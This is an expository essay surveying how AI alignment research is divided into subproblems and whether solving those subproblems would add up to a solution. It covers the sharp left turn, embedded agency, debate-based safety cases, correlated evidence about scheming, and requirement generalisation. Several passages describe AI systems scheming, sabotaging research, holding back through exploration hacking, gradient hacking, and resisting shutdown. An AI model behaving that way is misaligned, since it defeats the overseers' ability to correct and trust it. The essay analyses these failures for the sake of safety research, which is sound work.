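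For example, a string might list 1,000 towns in the order a driver should visit them, and f might give shorter routes a higher score. Anyone can add up the distances, so research groups could compete on this as they once competed on ImageNet. The author hoped to replace the comparison with people with a purely mathematical standard, such as beating every circuit up to a certain size. Computer scientists could then work on the problem without an opinion about alignment.

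This half leaves out the string's effect on the people who read it. The author acknowledged that a plan that scored well on f could still manipulate or harm them. This half also omits that the optimiser is a physical machine inside the world its plans would change.

For the half about values, the author relied on indirect normativity, which means describing a process that would discover what is good instead of listing good things. For instance, one could define the right outcome as what a rational agent would want under ideal conditions. The author thought this was extremely hard, and maybe not much easier than the whole alignment problem, but hoped that existing proposals had nearly completed it. Even a perfect statement of values would not by itself make a machine act on it. Writing one also runs into MIRI's difficulty with diamond, because a formula about human welfare has to pick out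 humans, just as a formula about diamond has to pick out carbon.

The division also hides how the two halves depend on each other. The author argued that the combined system would be safe because people can always write the string "do nothing", so the optimiser's plan would have to be at least as good. That is true only if f correctly scores every plan the optimiser might find. Suppose f wrongly gives a nearly perfect score to one plan in a billion. A committee that compares a hundred plans has about one chance in ten million of meeting a bad one. An optimiser that can search a trillion plans will find about a thousand bad ones, and will probably choose one of them. The people writing the formula therefore can't know how accurate it has to be unless they know how powerful the optimiser is.

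A referee would also have trouble, because a formula of arithmetic can define functions that no program can calculate, and a formula for what people would want under ideal conditions could well define one of them. The optimisation problem is concrete for practice cases such as a driver's route, which is easy to measure, but it may not be concrete for the case that matters.

The author admitted choosing this division by intuition, since there was no paradigm to guide the choice, and hoped that people who accepted it could then cooperate more easily. This concedes Byrnes's point but limits its effect, because intuition is needed only once, at the start. If that intuition is wrong, however, a great deal of careful, well-organised work could be based on it. The author seems to have been aware of this, and asked readers to suggest better divisions.

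### Components and situations

Another forum essay suggests why this kind of division goes wrong. People can divide alignment in two ways. They can separate the general task of aligning any system with human values into components that have to work together, or they can list particular tasks, each requiring a certain kind of good behaviour in a certain situation, and solve them one at a time.

A carmaker that gives the engine and the brakes to different teams may discover that a heavier engine needs stronger brakes. If each team instead designs a whole car, one for dry roads and the other for ice, neither team overlooks how the engine affects the brakes.

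Researchers usually divide alignment into outer alignment, which means giving a system the right objective, and inner alignment, which means getting the trained system to pursue it. The 2023 proposal divides it in roughly the same way. The essay's author points out that this division depends on where one draws the edge of the system. If a developer puts a harmless program around a dangerous AI and calls the whole package "the AI", any alignment failure becomes an inner one, although the danger is unchanged.

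Christiano's distinction between low and high stakes is an example of dividing by situation. When stakes are low, no small number of bad decisions matters much, so developers can notice mistakes and retrain the system. When they are high, a single failure could be a disaster. Each situation gives researchers an extra fact to use, and methods for both would point towards a solution to the whole problem. (The essay notes that low-stakes situations may not really exist, if switching on any very capable system could be catastrophic, but its author still thinks they are useful to study.)

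Without the extra facts, the problem may be impossible to solve. If researchers have to align any system at all, a critic can always imagine one clever enough to foresee their method and get around it. Specifying the situation limits which systems the critic can propose. But the answer is then less general, and somebody must be able to tell which situation they are actually in.

The value of dividing alignment into subproblems depends on how much they have in common. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI expects all powerful minds to share a deep structure that works against alignment. If so, the same difficulty will turn up in every situation researchers list, and any division into components will split it between them. If minds are more varied, researchers may find good methods for many situations without a general theory.

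The essay predicts from this that, if minds are varied, people should learn to align modest systems before they understand minds in general. Something like that has happened, since developers train chatbots to follow instructions reasonably well without the general theory that MIRI wanted. But METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol shows that developers haven't aligned even present systems reliably. The essay also warns that people might solve enough of the small problems to release their systems without understanding them well enough to handle what comes next.

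### Soares and Christiano on the hard parts

The strongest believers in a common core don't think we can learn much from this success. Nate Soares, who was running MIRI at the time, reviewed more than ten proposals in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) and concluded that most of the field was working on something other than that core.

In an earlier post, Soares had described what he thought was the central difficulty. He expects that at some point an AI system will start to work well far outside the conditions of its training, but that its good behaviour won't carry over in the same way. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

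Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes, and it did so by giving them hunger and a sex drive. When their descendants became clever enough to understand genes, they still wanted food and sex for their own sake, and they invented condoms. Soares thinks that many different training tasks teach the same general lessons about thinking accurately, so a system that learns them can apply them almost anywhere. He sees no comparable force pulling its goals towards the ones its developers want, and he argues that a capable system with other goals has a reason to resist correction.

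He imagines a company that trains an AI in many games and simulations. The company teaches the AI to let certain characters switch it off, to avoid stripping the landscape in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. Each effort succeeds, and the company decides that alignment is easy. Then the AI's abilities improve sharply, and its training to accept being switched off stops working.

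Soares applied this to ELK, the plan to train a reporter that honestly reveals what an AI system knows. Some of the system's new abilities might not come from gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts a network in small steps, just as most human technology comes from culture and not from genes, so training might be unable to correct them quickly. The system's concepts might also change too fast for the reporter to follow. Somebody who had studied mammals' brains as they evolved might understand vision well and still be unprepared for people thinking about topology. If the reporter did keep up, it would itself be a very capable system that somebody had to keep honest.

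Soares made a similar objection to Eric Drexler's proposal to divide the AI instead of the research problem, using many limited services with no single system in charge. He expects that either the services will be too weak to matter, or one of them will contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem.

Soares wrote most of these exchanges as imaginary dialogues and apologised for any views he had misrepresented. He said he would start to like the odds if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly unrelated ideas, each of which would solve a big part of the central problem if it worked. That would also divide the work, but each group would be attempting the hard part itself.

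Paul Christiano replied in the comments that the productive approach was to find the hardest difficulties people could describe concretely and try to make progress on those, while accepting that others would appear. He suspected that Soares was relying on a broad intuition that neither experiments nor formal reasoning had tested much, and that it was too imprecise to help researchers choose what to work on.

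Christiano used "concrete" to mean examples of the difficulty, with an account of how each would make a particular method fail. This is a weaker standard than a problem whose solution a neutral referee could check. He offered four ways a system might gain abilities outside ordinary training: it might search internally for good ideas, patterns of thought might compete inside it and the most successful spread, it might work out how to think better, or it might use entirely new algorithms. Some of these looked like real problems to him, but none looked fatal to his approach. He asked Soares what computation the system might be doing that would defeat the reporter.

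John Wentworth, who later wrote the essay on streetlighting, sided with Soares. He thought Christiano was assuming that stating the problem faithfully was not the hard part. When the same obstacle keeps turning up in different plans, Wentworth wants researchers to try to formalise it, even if they can't yet describe it properly. Christiano said he would agree if the idea of the sharp left turn had come from such a pattern, but he thought it hadn't, because existing plans failed for more basic reasons that people could already describe.

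Christiano compared the dispute to an argument about secure communication, though he admitted that this was far from a fair summary of the other side's view. In his analogy, a cryptographer wants to stop attackers from placing themselves between two people and reading their messages, and a sceptic objects that the real difficulty is that security is very hard. Christiano thought that people who are good at security spend most of their time on particular threats. A reader added a third character, an engineer working on quantum computers for an intelligence agency, who might break the system through an assumption the cryptographer had never examined.

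Each side has identified a weakness in the other. Researchers who work only on difficulties they can describe may miss the one that matters. Christiano agreed that this would be a problem for his approach if somebody had a good argument that plans would fail but couldn't give an example. But researchers who look for a hidden core may spend years trying to state a problem that doesn't exist, as another reader pointed out.

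One commenter made Soares's worry more concrete than his post did by imagining a language model that can keep notes after its training has finished. The model writes down hypotheses, tests them, records what works and uses the notes to write better instructions for itself. It could become more capable without further training, and a reporter trained alongside the original model might not understand the notes, especially if they were in code. The agents in Anthropic's study of April 2026 did something mildly similar when they posted findings in a shared forum and used one another's code. Nothing in that study suggests that their goals changed or their ideas became unreadable, but researchers could now test for both. Christiano's demand for examples seems to have been a good way to turn Soares's intuition into an experiment.

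That might not satisfy Soares, who wrote that he didn't expect much more advance evidence than people already had. He said a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might seeing systems pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he couldn't say in advance which levels.

### Several views of one confusion

Soares counted Scott Garrabrant of MIRI among the few people attacking the hard parts. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats the fact that an AI is part of the world it acts on as the central puzzle. The 2023 division had set that fact aside to get a tidy mathematical problem.

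"Embedded Agency" compares two agents. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and affects the game only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is already a good theory of agents like Alexei. It works much like MIRI's brute-force program for the indestructible box, by weighing up every world that a computer program could generate.

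Emmy is a robot living in the world she wants to change. The world is bigger than she is, so she can't store an accurate model of it. She is made of the same material as everything else, and she can alter herself. There is also no clear boundary at which the world's effects on her stop and her own actions begin. Demski and Garrabrant use these complications to pick out four subproblems:

- Decision theory: how can Emmy compare her options, when what she will do is just another fact about the world?
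- Embedded world-models: how can she reason about a world that doesn't fit in her head?
- Robust delegation: how can she build a more intelligent successor that still serves her goals?
- Subsystem alignment: how can she keep her own parts from working against her?

"Embedded Agency" warns readers not to treat the complications behind its subproblems as separate. Emmy, the paper's example of an embedded agent, can improve herself because she is made of parts. Because the world is much larger than she is, it may contain copies of her, in which case it isn't clear whether she is choosing for herself or for all of them. The paper describes the subproblems as belonging to a single concept.

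One of their examples shows that even a simple decision can involve the whole confusion. An agent that wants money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program and decides by looking for proofs about what would happen if it took each bill. If it proves that taking the $5 would earn more, it takes the $5. If it finds no such proof, it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, this seemingly safe agent always takes the $5.

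The trouble comes from the following statement, which we can call P:

If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0.

Suppose the agent could prove P. It would then take the $5 and get $5, so the first part of P would be true. The second part would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent didn't take the $10. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can work this out for itself. A result called Löb's theorem then applies. Writing □ for "it is provable that", the theorem is

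□(□P → P) → □P

If you can prove that a proof of P would make P true, you can prove P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P, and takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would get it nothing. More thinking doesn't help, since the proof is logically correct.

This result is concrete because any logician can check it, but it is much less clear what would count as a solution. One could tell the agent to take the larger bill, but that wouldn't explain how an agent that can predict its own choice should think about the choices it won't make. Decision theory here depends on how the agent reasons about itself, which also matters for robust delegation.

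Demski and Garrabrant compare their work to science and most other alignment research to engineering. An engineer starts from what a system has to do and works backwards to the problems that need solving, while Demski and Garrabrant start from puzzles that confuse them and work forwards, hoping to understand enough that the alignment problem becomes more manageable. They don't claim that future AI systems will fail because they are bad at these puzzles. They treat each of the four subproblems as a way to approach the central mystery, and they don't expect the four answers together to make an AI system safe.

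Wyeth and Hutter (2025) made some of the confusion more precise in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They tried to state the failures commonly attributed to AIXI formally and prove that they happen, focusing on a version of AIXI that treats its own actions as part of the history it is predicting. Their work supports the idea that a vague subproblem can become checkable later, although it took six years after *Embedded Agency* to get this far in stating what goes wrong.

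The main objection to this way of working is that it may take too long. Soares sympathised with the approach but thought that, at the last decade's rate of progress, it might take a century to understand minds well enough to align them. Another objection is that this understanding may be unnecessary. Demski and Garrabrant note that evolution produced human brains without any such understanding, and AI developers have built very capable systems by a comparable kind of search. They reply that this kind of search worries them because it can produce a system that does well in training while pursuing aims of its own.

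### When a wrong division is still useful

Researchers can learn from a bad division if the connection they overlooked causes a failure they can see. The proof about the $5 shows that choosing between two bills is not a self-contained problem, though it looks like one. The Leyden jar came from a poor theory of electricity, but other schools still had to explain the jar. People who proposed methods for ELK learned what was wrong with their proposals from counterexamples that anyone could follow.

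A division misleads people when every piece goes well and the missing connection between the pieces matters only later. Soares's imaginary company, for example, succeeded at each task it set itself. Under the 2023 division, the people building the optimiser could keep beating humans on test functions while the others wrote an ever more detailed formula for human values. Both groups could honestly report progress for years without discovering that the formula was too inaccurate for that optimiser.

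The two groups could find out sooner by joining rough versions of the two halves. For example, they could write a crude formula for some simple goal that people can judge directly, and give it to increasingly powerful optimisers. If the plans got worse as the optimisers got more powerful, the groups would know that they couldn't work separately. This test would catch some mistakes that neither group would notice alone, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement with Soares, who expects the worst failure to appear suddenly.

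It also matters how hard a division is to abandon. Christiano and his colleagues could drop a method in an afternoon if somebody found a counterexample. A funder that has given fifty departments money for separate pieces can't reconsider so easily, because students have begun their doctorates and journal editors expect papers on those pieces. Gloor thought that progress in a field without a paradigm often comes from one person or a small group in close contact, and doubted that it comes from many people working through a list. He gave no evidence for this, but small groups can at least try several divisions before anyone recruits for one of them.

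Demski and Garrabrant describe a problem with dividing work inside an AI system that also applies to a research field. A system that builds houses might create a subsystem to build the stairs. If the subsystem is designed only to make good stairs, it may ruin the house. But if it has to model everything about houses, dividing the work saves nothing. Demski and Garrabrant want the smaller goal to refer back to the larger one without containing all of it, and they don't yet know how to arrange this for an AI. Researchers are in a better position than the subsystem because they can talk to the people working on the other subproblems.

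## Does solving the subproblems solve the whole?

Suppose people divide the alignment problem sensibly and every group solves its piece. Somebody then has to decide whether to deploy a system more capable than its overseers. For that they need a complete solution, meaning a method that would make such a system safe to deploy, along with grounds for trusting the method. Whether the solved pieces add up to a complete solution depends partly on how much people expect a solution to do.

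### How much a solution has to do

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith starts from two goals. One is to avoid a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power in ways neither their users nor designers intended, until they dominate the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. The other is to gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as cures for diseases. By "superintelligent" he means vastly better than any human expert at almost every kind of thinking. He counts the alignment problem as solved if people reach both goals, have built superintelligent agents, and can safely get those agents to do their best work.

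He also describes ways of escaping disaster without solving the problem. People avoid the problem if they never build such agents, and they might still get most of the benefits from weaker AI systems or from enhancing human minds. They handle it if they build the agents but can use them safely only for a few tasks, such as research in mathematics. Either choice could shorten the list of subproblems. For example, a company that asks only for formal proofs can check them with a program, so it has less need for a way to judge advice that no human can evaluate.

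Other people expect more from a solution. Carlsmith lists several stricter standards and sets them aside:

- Safety at all scales: people could go on to build the most powerful agents that are physically possible, and do so safely.
- Fully competitive safety: they could do this as fast as even the most reckless rival.
- Permanent safety: nobody ever loses control of AI again.
- Complete alignment: the AI fully shares the values that people would endorse after ideal reflection.

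His main hope is that the first safe superintelligent systems will help people build the next ones, or tell them that going further isn't safe. He reasons that if those systems try their hardest and can't find a safe way to continue, humans wouldn't have found one either.

The standard for solving the whole problem affects which solved subproblems count toward it. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" seeks a method that would keep working as models become more capable. Carlsmith doesn't require the same techniques to work at every level of ability. A method that works only for the first superintelligent systems could therefore be part of a solution by Carlsmith's standard, but it would fail the ELK standard.

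His standard is also modest because a company could meet it while somebody else's rogue AI was already loose. He says that solving the problem in his sense is not enough to keep people safe afterwards. He also defines success by the outcome, so a reckless company could in principle succeed by luck, but the people deciding whether to switch a system on need evidence beforehand.

### Parts that must all work, and safeguards in layers

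Suppose a plan has five parts, each part works with probability 90%, and a failure in one tells us nothing about the others. If the plan needs all five, the chance that it works is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

Now suppose the five parts are safeguards, any one of which is enough to stop a disaster, and each catches 90% of failures. The share that gets past all of them is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

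or one in 100,000. The parts are equally good in both cases. To make the first plan work 99% of the time, its builders would have to raise each part to about 99.8%, whereas the second plan tolerates rather poor parts.

Both results assume that the parts fail independently. If the five necessary parts tend to fail together, the plan that needs all of them has a better than 59% chance of success, rising to 90% if they always fail together. Shared failures make the layered plan less reliable. If a hidden flaw disables all five safeguards just 1% of the time, at least one failure in 100 gets through, a thousand times more than if the safeguards failed independently.

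Alignment researchers picture the problem both as a set of jointly necessary parts and as layers. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats some parts as jointly necessary when it says that alignment methods must together address three problems, including scalable oversight. What Carlsmith calls a classic strand of thinking about alignment does the same. It holds that nobody can contain or correct a superintelligent system with long-term goals, so its goals have to be exactly right. Carlsmith doesn't take this for granted. He expects that limits on what a system can do, rules such as "don't lie", and the ability to shut the system down will all help, which is closer to the layered view.

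Nate Soares's "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly improve and its good behaviour doesn't keep up, can be read as a warning about layered safeguards. If he is right, one event could defeat many safeguards that looked unrelated.

Plans to automate alignment research also depend on a series of assessments over time, each relying on the one before. Bowkis and colleagues describe a programme in which each generation of AI agents helps to establish that the next one is safe. Each assessment has to cover both whether the new agent is safe and whether people will be able to judge its research well enough to assess its successor. The hope is that small steps keep each assessment manageable. But if each handover independently had a 95% chance of going well, ten would all go well only about 60% of the time.

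### Sound results and a false conclusion

Whoever decides about a new system has to combine a lot of evidence into what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment. In their setting, this is an estimate of the probability that the next AI agent isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The assessment could be a formal written argument, a risk report or one person's judgement.

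Bowkis and colleagues point out that an assessment can go wrong even when every piece of research behind it is correct, within its own stated uncertainty. They imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do, and that theory is false, the papers can mislead together.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Before reading anything, an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the model schemes. Each paper reports a test that a safe model passes with probability 0.8 and a scheming model with probability 0.4. The model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the chance that it schemes is

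0.4¹⁰ / (0.4¹⁰ + 0.8¹⁰) = 1 / 1,025 ≈ 0.1%

Suppose, though, that all ten tests rest on one assumption, such as that a scheming model would leave a certain trace in its internal workings. There is a 20% chance that the assumption is false, and in that case a scheming model passes each test as easily as a safe one. The two probabilities of ten passes are now

if the model schemes: 0.8 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0216

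if the model is safe: 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.1074

and the chance that it schemes is 0.0216 / (0.0216 + 0.1074), or about 17%. The assessor who treated the papers as independent was wrong by a factor of more than 150, although no paper contained a mistake.

More papers of the same sort hardly help:

| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming, if independent | Chance of scheming, with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
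| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 17% |

After the fifth paper, nearly all of the remaining doubt is about the assumption. A single study that cut the chance that the assumption is false from 20% to 2% would lower the chance of scheming to about 2%. No number of further tests could lower it that far. But researchers have little reason to do that study if their field measures progress by counting papers or benchmark results.

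In this example, the assessor knows about the shared assumption and can quantify it. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about assumptions that nobody has noticed. Papers may share methods and concepts, and their human reviewers share biases. If AI agents do the research, they may also share training data and even weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Agents can also produce far more papers than people can read closely, which creates more opportunities for hidden connections.

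Comparing the papers two at a time may not reveal the problem, because three or more results can depend on one another even when no two of them do. For example, suppose a lamp turns on only when two fair coin tosses match. Seeing one coin doesn't help you predict whether the lamp is on, but you can work it out once you see both.

The connections between subproblems can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking, the arguments in every paper that had ruled this out as beyond current models would fail at the same time.

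An assessor could try to use less evidence by asking an AI agent to pick out the few most important papers. Bowkis and colleagues reply that the assessor would then have to trust the agent's choice of papers instead. They are more hopeful about methods from forecasting and safety engineering, including Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of which pieces of evidence depend on which. They also suggest testing whether AI agents can combine connected evidence correctly, using collections of related events whose outcomes are already known, and this is a concrete problem that researchers could start on now.

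### Starting from the safety argument

People can avoid some of these difficulties by first writing the argument that would justify deploying a system, then looking for places where the argument fails, instead of solving problems and hoping that the results add up.

Safety engineers call such an argument a safety case, meaning a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. UK AISI announced in 2025 that its alignment team would write rough safety cases, called sketches, for promising approaches to alignment. It expected that it could state many of the gaps in these sketches as well-defined subproblems in existing academic fields. UK AISI thinks researchers who can't tell which problems are most critical drift towards whatever is theoretically appealing or easy to test, much as Wentworth's streetlighting researchers do. A map of how the problems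 depend on each other would also let many people work at the same time, an advantage that *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) explains.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed example. In it, a company uses a slightly superhuman AI agent to do AI research in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, and the agent works on it for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take one or two weeks of human labour. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results.

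To make the agent honest, the company trains it through debate. One copy of the model, the prover, breaks its answer down into smaller claims. Another copy, the estimator, says how probable each one is. A program that imitates human judges settles the smallest claims, and training rewards both copies according to the outcome. The company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the models to play the game about as well as possible, so that neither could gain much by playing differently.
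2. Models that play this well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the agent is in use, because the company keeps training it.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The argument works only if all four claims are true. A developer who was 90% sure of each claim, with unrelated reasons for doubt, would be only about 66% sure that all four were true. Buhl and colleagues treat the claims as true or false to keep the sketch readable, but say that a real safety case should use probabilities.

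Trying to defend the claims shows where research is missing. The first claim fails if a model deliberately avoids certain winning moves in training so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and nobody yet knows how to rule it out. One idea is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back.

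The second claim has several gaps. A dishonest debater might win with an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither side could find in a reasonable amount of computing time. Human judges might make systematic mistakes, which training would then reward. Slight changes in the probabilities of the small claims might also change the outcome of a debate a lot.

Outsiders could work on several of these gaps without settling what alignment is. Theoretical computer scientists could try to prove or disprove that honest play is the best strategy in a given debate game for players with limited computing power, and a referee could check the proof. Experimenters could measure how often human judges fall for a certain kind of argument. In both cases, the researchers would know which claim their result supports.

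The sketch also shows how the pieces depend on each other. Getting a model to explore every winning strategy is useful only if the game rewards correct answers. If it rewards something else, the model will get better at that instead. Two teams working from a plain list of subproblems might not notice that one team's success with exploration could make the other team's failure to reward correct answers worse.

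Another advantage is that gaps in the argument are visible. Buhl and colleagues draw the argument as a diagram with a box for the evidence behind each claim, and they leave the box empty where they have no evidence. One empty box belongs to the claim that exploration hacking is the main thing that could stop training from reaching good play, a claim they call mostly a hunch. The 2016 list of concrete problems didn't show missing evidence this way, because it wasn't an argument that anything was safe.

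### Where the safety argument still needs judgement

Somebody has to choose which argument to write. Buhl and colleagues think their structure would still work with a better form of debate. But if debate didn't work at all, some of the subproblems would lose much of their value, even if people had solved them well. The sketch also covers only a setting where single mistakes do little damage. If one mistake could be disastrous, the company couldn't correct the agent by further training, and the third claim would need a different and much harder defence.

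Whether the list of problems is complete is also a matter of judgement, because no referee can say when to stop looking for more. For the second claim, the diagram needs a statement that the debate process has no further problems, and the proposed evidence is that people have tried hard enough to find some. The same kind of evidence would let the builder win in ELK.

The separate checks may also miss the same errors. The plan is to use the agent's research paper only if it passes every one of several debates about whether it is true. But the same model takes part in every debate, so the debates may not be independent. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a true but subtly misleading paper might get through. If such a paper passes one debate because of something about the model or the question, it will probably pass the rest.

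They suggested in 2025 that a developer could combine several independent arguments, each with flaws, into a decent safety case. The next year, Buhl, Pfau and Geoffrey Irving worked with Bowkis on the paper about evidence that isn't independent. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing forms of debate don't solve the problem of combining such evidence. Those forms combine the partial answers by deduction, in which true steps guarantee a true conclusion, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on each other. Some of the smaller questions also remain matters of opinion. Experts may disagree about "How relevant is this experiment to whether the next agent schemes?" just as much as they do about "Is the next agent safe?" Dividing the question helps only if the smaller ones are easier to judge correctly, and Bowkis and colleagues don't know how often they are.

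UK AISI has said much the same about safety cases in general. It isn't sure how much structure they should have and expects most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a different criticism, from the perspective of safety engineering. In older safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while alignment researchers have mostly presented theirs as a justification at the end of development. This criticism only partly applies to the debate sketch, which is meant to guide research on systems that don't exist yet. But the sketch starts with a technique and sets out what would make it safe to rely on, whereas an engineer would more often start with everything that could go wrong in the company.

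### Requirements that nobody listed

Any choice of subproblems may leave something out. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose treating this as a statistical problem. They ask how likely a system is to meet the requirements its developers didn't think of if it meets the ones they did.

Machine-learning theorists already have a framework, called PAC learning (for "probably approximately correct"), for judging from a sample of examples how a program will do on new ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua extend it from examples to requirements. Each requirement has a way of measuring errors, a set of situations to measure them in, and a limit on the average error. The aim is to make this probability small:

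P(a randomly chosen requirement has an average error above its limit)

They give the example of a self-driving car. If developers train it only to imitate human drivers, it can raise its average score by predicting exactly where people drive on wide, empty roads, even as it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards. The new rule sets separate requirements for ordinary driving and for avoiding hazards. Once the car meets the limit for ordinary driving, further improvement there gets no credit, so it can't make up for hitting people.

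Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then prove how much testing is enough. Suppose all errors lie between 0 and 1, and the developers want to show that at most 1% of requirements exceed their limit by more than 0.1. They pick 600 new requirements at random and test the system on 35 new examples of each. If more than 1% of requirements exceeded their limit by that much, the system would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 600. The result holds for any system, however complicated, provided the developers finish building it before choosing the tests.

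Chatbot developers could apply this fairly directly. The agents that searched for alignment methods in August 2026 faced a small-scale version, since the researchers had held back one benchmark for each fault. The theorem also estimates how much evidence such a test provides, and suggests that one hidden benchmark provides rather little.

The guarantee depends entirely on the collection of requirements that the developers sample from. If a kind of requirement is missing from the collection, random sampling can't find it. The benchmarks that researchers happen to write are also not a random sample of what people want from AI. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest having an AI agent generate the requirements, but they warn that it might have the same blind spots as the system under test, which is the same problem as with the ten papers.

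The rule also counts all violations equally, however much each one matters. A system that violates 1% of 10,000 requirements violates 100 of them, and "let people switch you off" could be one. A low average failure rate therefore isn't enough if safety depends on every critical part working. Developers can give critical requirements more weight, but only if they already know which ones are critical.

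Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove less about training. They describe a method that repeatedly puts more weight on whichever requirements the system is failing, and show that the system eventually meets all the requirements used in training. The proof assumes that some single system could meet all of them with room to spare, and that ordinary training can find a good enough system for any weighting. They leave open when success on those requirements carries over to new ones, though getting it to carry over was the reason for the approach. So their reduction of alignment to generalisation restates the problem more precisely but, as they say themselves, the framework doesn't solve it.

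### Whether a solution is possible, or would be enough

All of this assumes that a complete solution exists. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that it doesn't, because people can't define alignment well enough, couldn't guarantee it even if they could define it, and wouldn't make society safe by guaranteeing it for each system.

The argument about definition is partly that people have different values, and partly that AI systems may change the values people later judge them by. If years of living with AI agents made people more willing to let them act alone, behaviour that looks misaligned today might later count as aligned.

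Großmann's case that alignment isn't solvable rests partly on theorems about computation. For sufficiently general programs, no procedure can decide in every case whether the program has a given property, and for ordinary neural networks the calculation can take impossibly long. He also cites a result that no finite set of observations can certify behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. The 600 tests above are consistent with that result because they support a conclusion about a fixed collection of requirements and allow for a small chance of error.

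These theorems concern the worst case, as Großmann says. They rule out a general method for certifying any system in any conditions, but they don't rule out building a particular system and giving good reasons to trust it in a particular setting. Similarly, no procedure can decide for every computer program whether it will eventually stop, yet programmers often write programs that provably do. Großmann accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions, and the debate sketch is meant to create such conditions with a sealed datacentre and a limited set of questions.

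He has a better practical argument about scale. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about ten times a day if people use it ten million times a day. That is tolerable if each failure is a bad answer someone can correct, but not if a single failure is a catastrophe. Claims like the fourth one in the debate sketch, that errors at the expected rate can't do unacceptable damage, therefore matter a great deal.

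Großmann's most important claim here is that "alignment does not compose". Systems that are safe separately may not be safe together. Someone could also ask a single model a series of questions, each with a harmless answer, and combine the answers into something dangerous. For example, a small group of hackers might get permissible help with reading logs, understanding an unfamiliar system and adapting some code, then use it to break into a target they would otherwise have given up on.

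Groups of AI agents can also behave worse than their members. Großmann describes work by Shen and colleagues, who built organisations out of models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The organisations were better than single models at achieving business goals but worse at following the ethical principles. He concedes that neither this study nor the similar ones he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The evidence therefore shows that present safety training doesn't reliably carry over to groups, not that perfectly aligned agents can form a misaligned group. It still suggests that testing one model at a time is inadequate.

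Großmann and Carlsmith disagree less than their titles suggest. Großmann rejects the idea that people can solve alignment once and for all and then safely resume AI development, and Carlsmith also leaves permanent safety out of his definition of solving alignment. Both think that aligning a system leaves much else to do. Großmann fears that waiting for a solution will delay other measures, such as monitoring the effects of AI on society and preparing institutions to respond quickly. That is a good reason not to wait, but it counts against working on alignment only if alignment work and these measures compete for the same money and people.

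His argument also suggests further subproblems. For example, researchers could test whether a group of agents that share computing power uses too much of it, and whether rules and penalties help the group recover. Each new level adds more things that have to go right. But a level also adds protection if it can notice and correct failures in the level below, as a company can when it monitors its agents.
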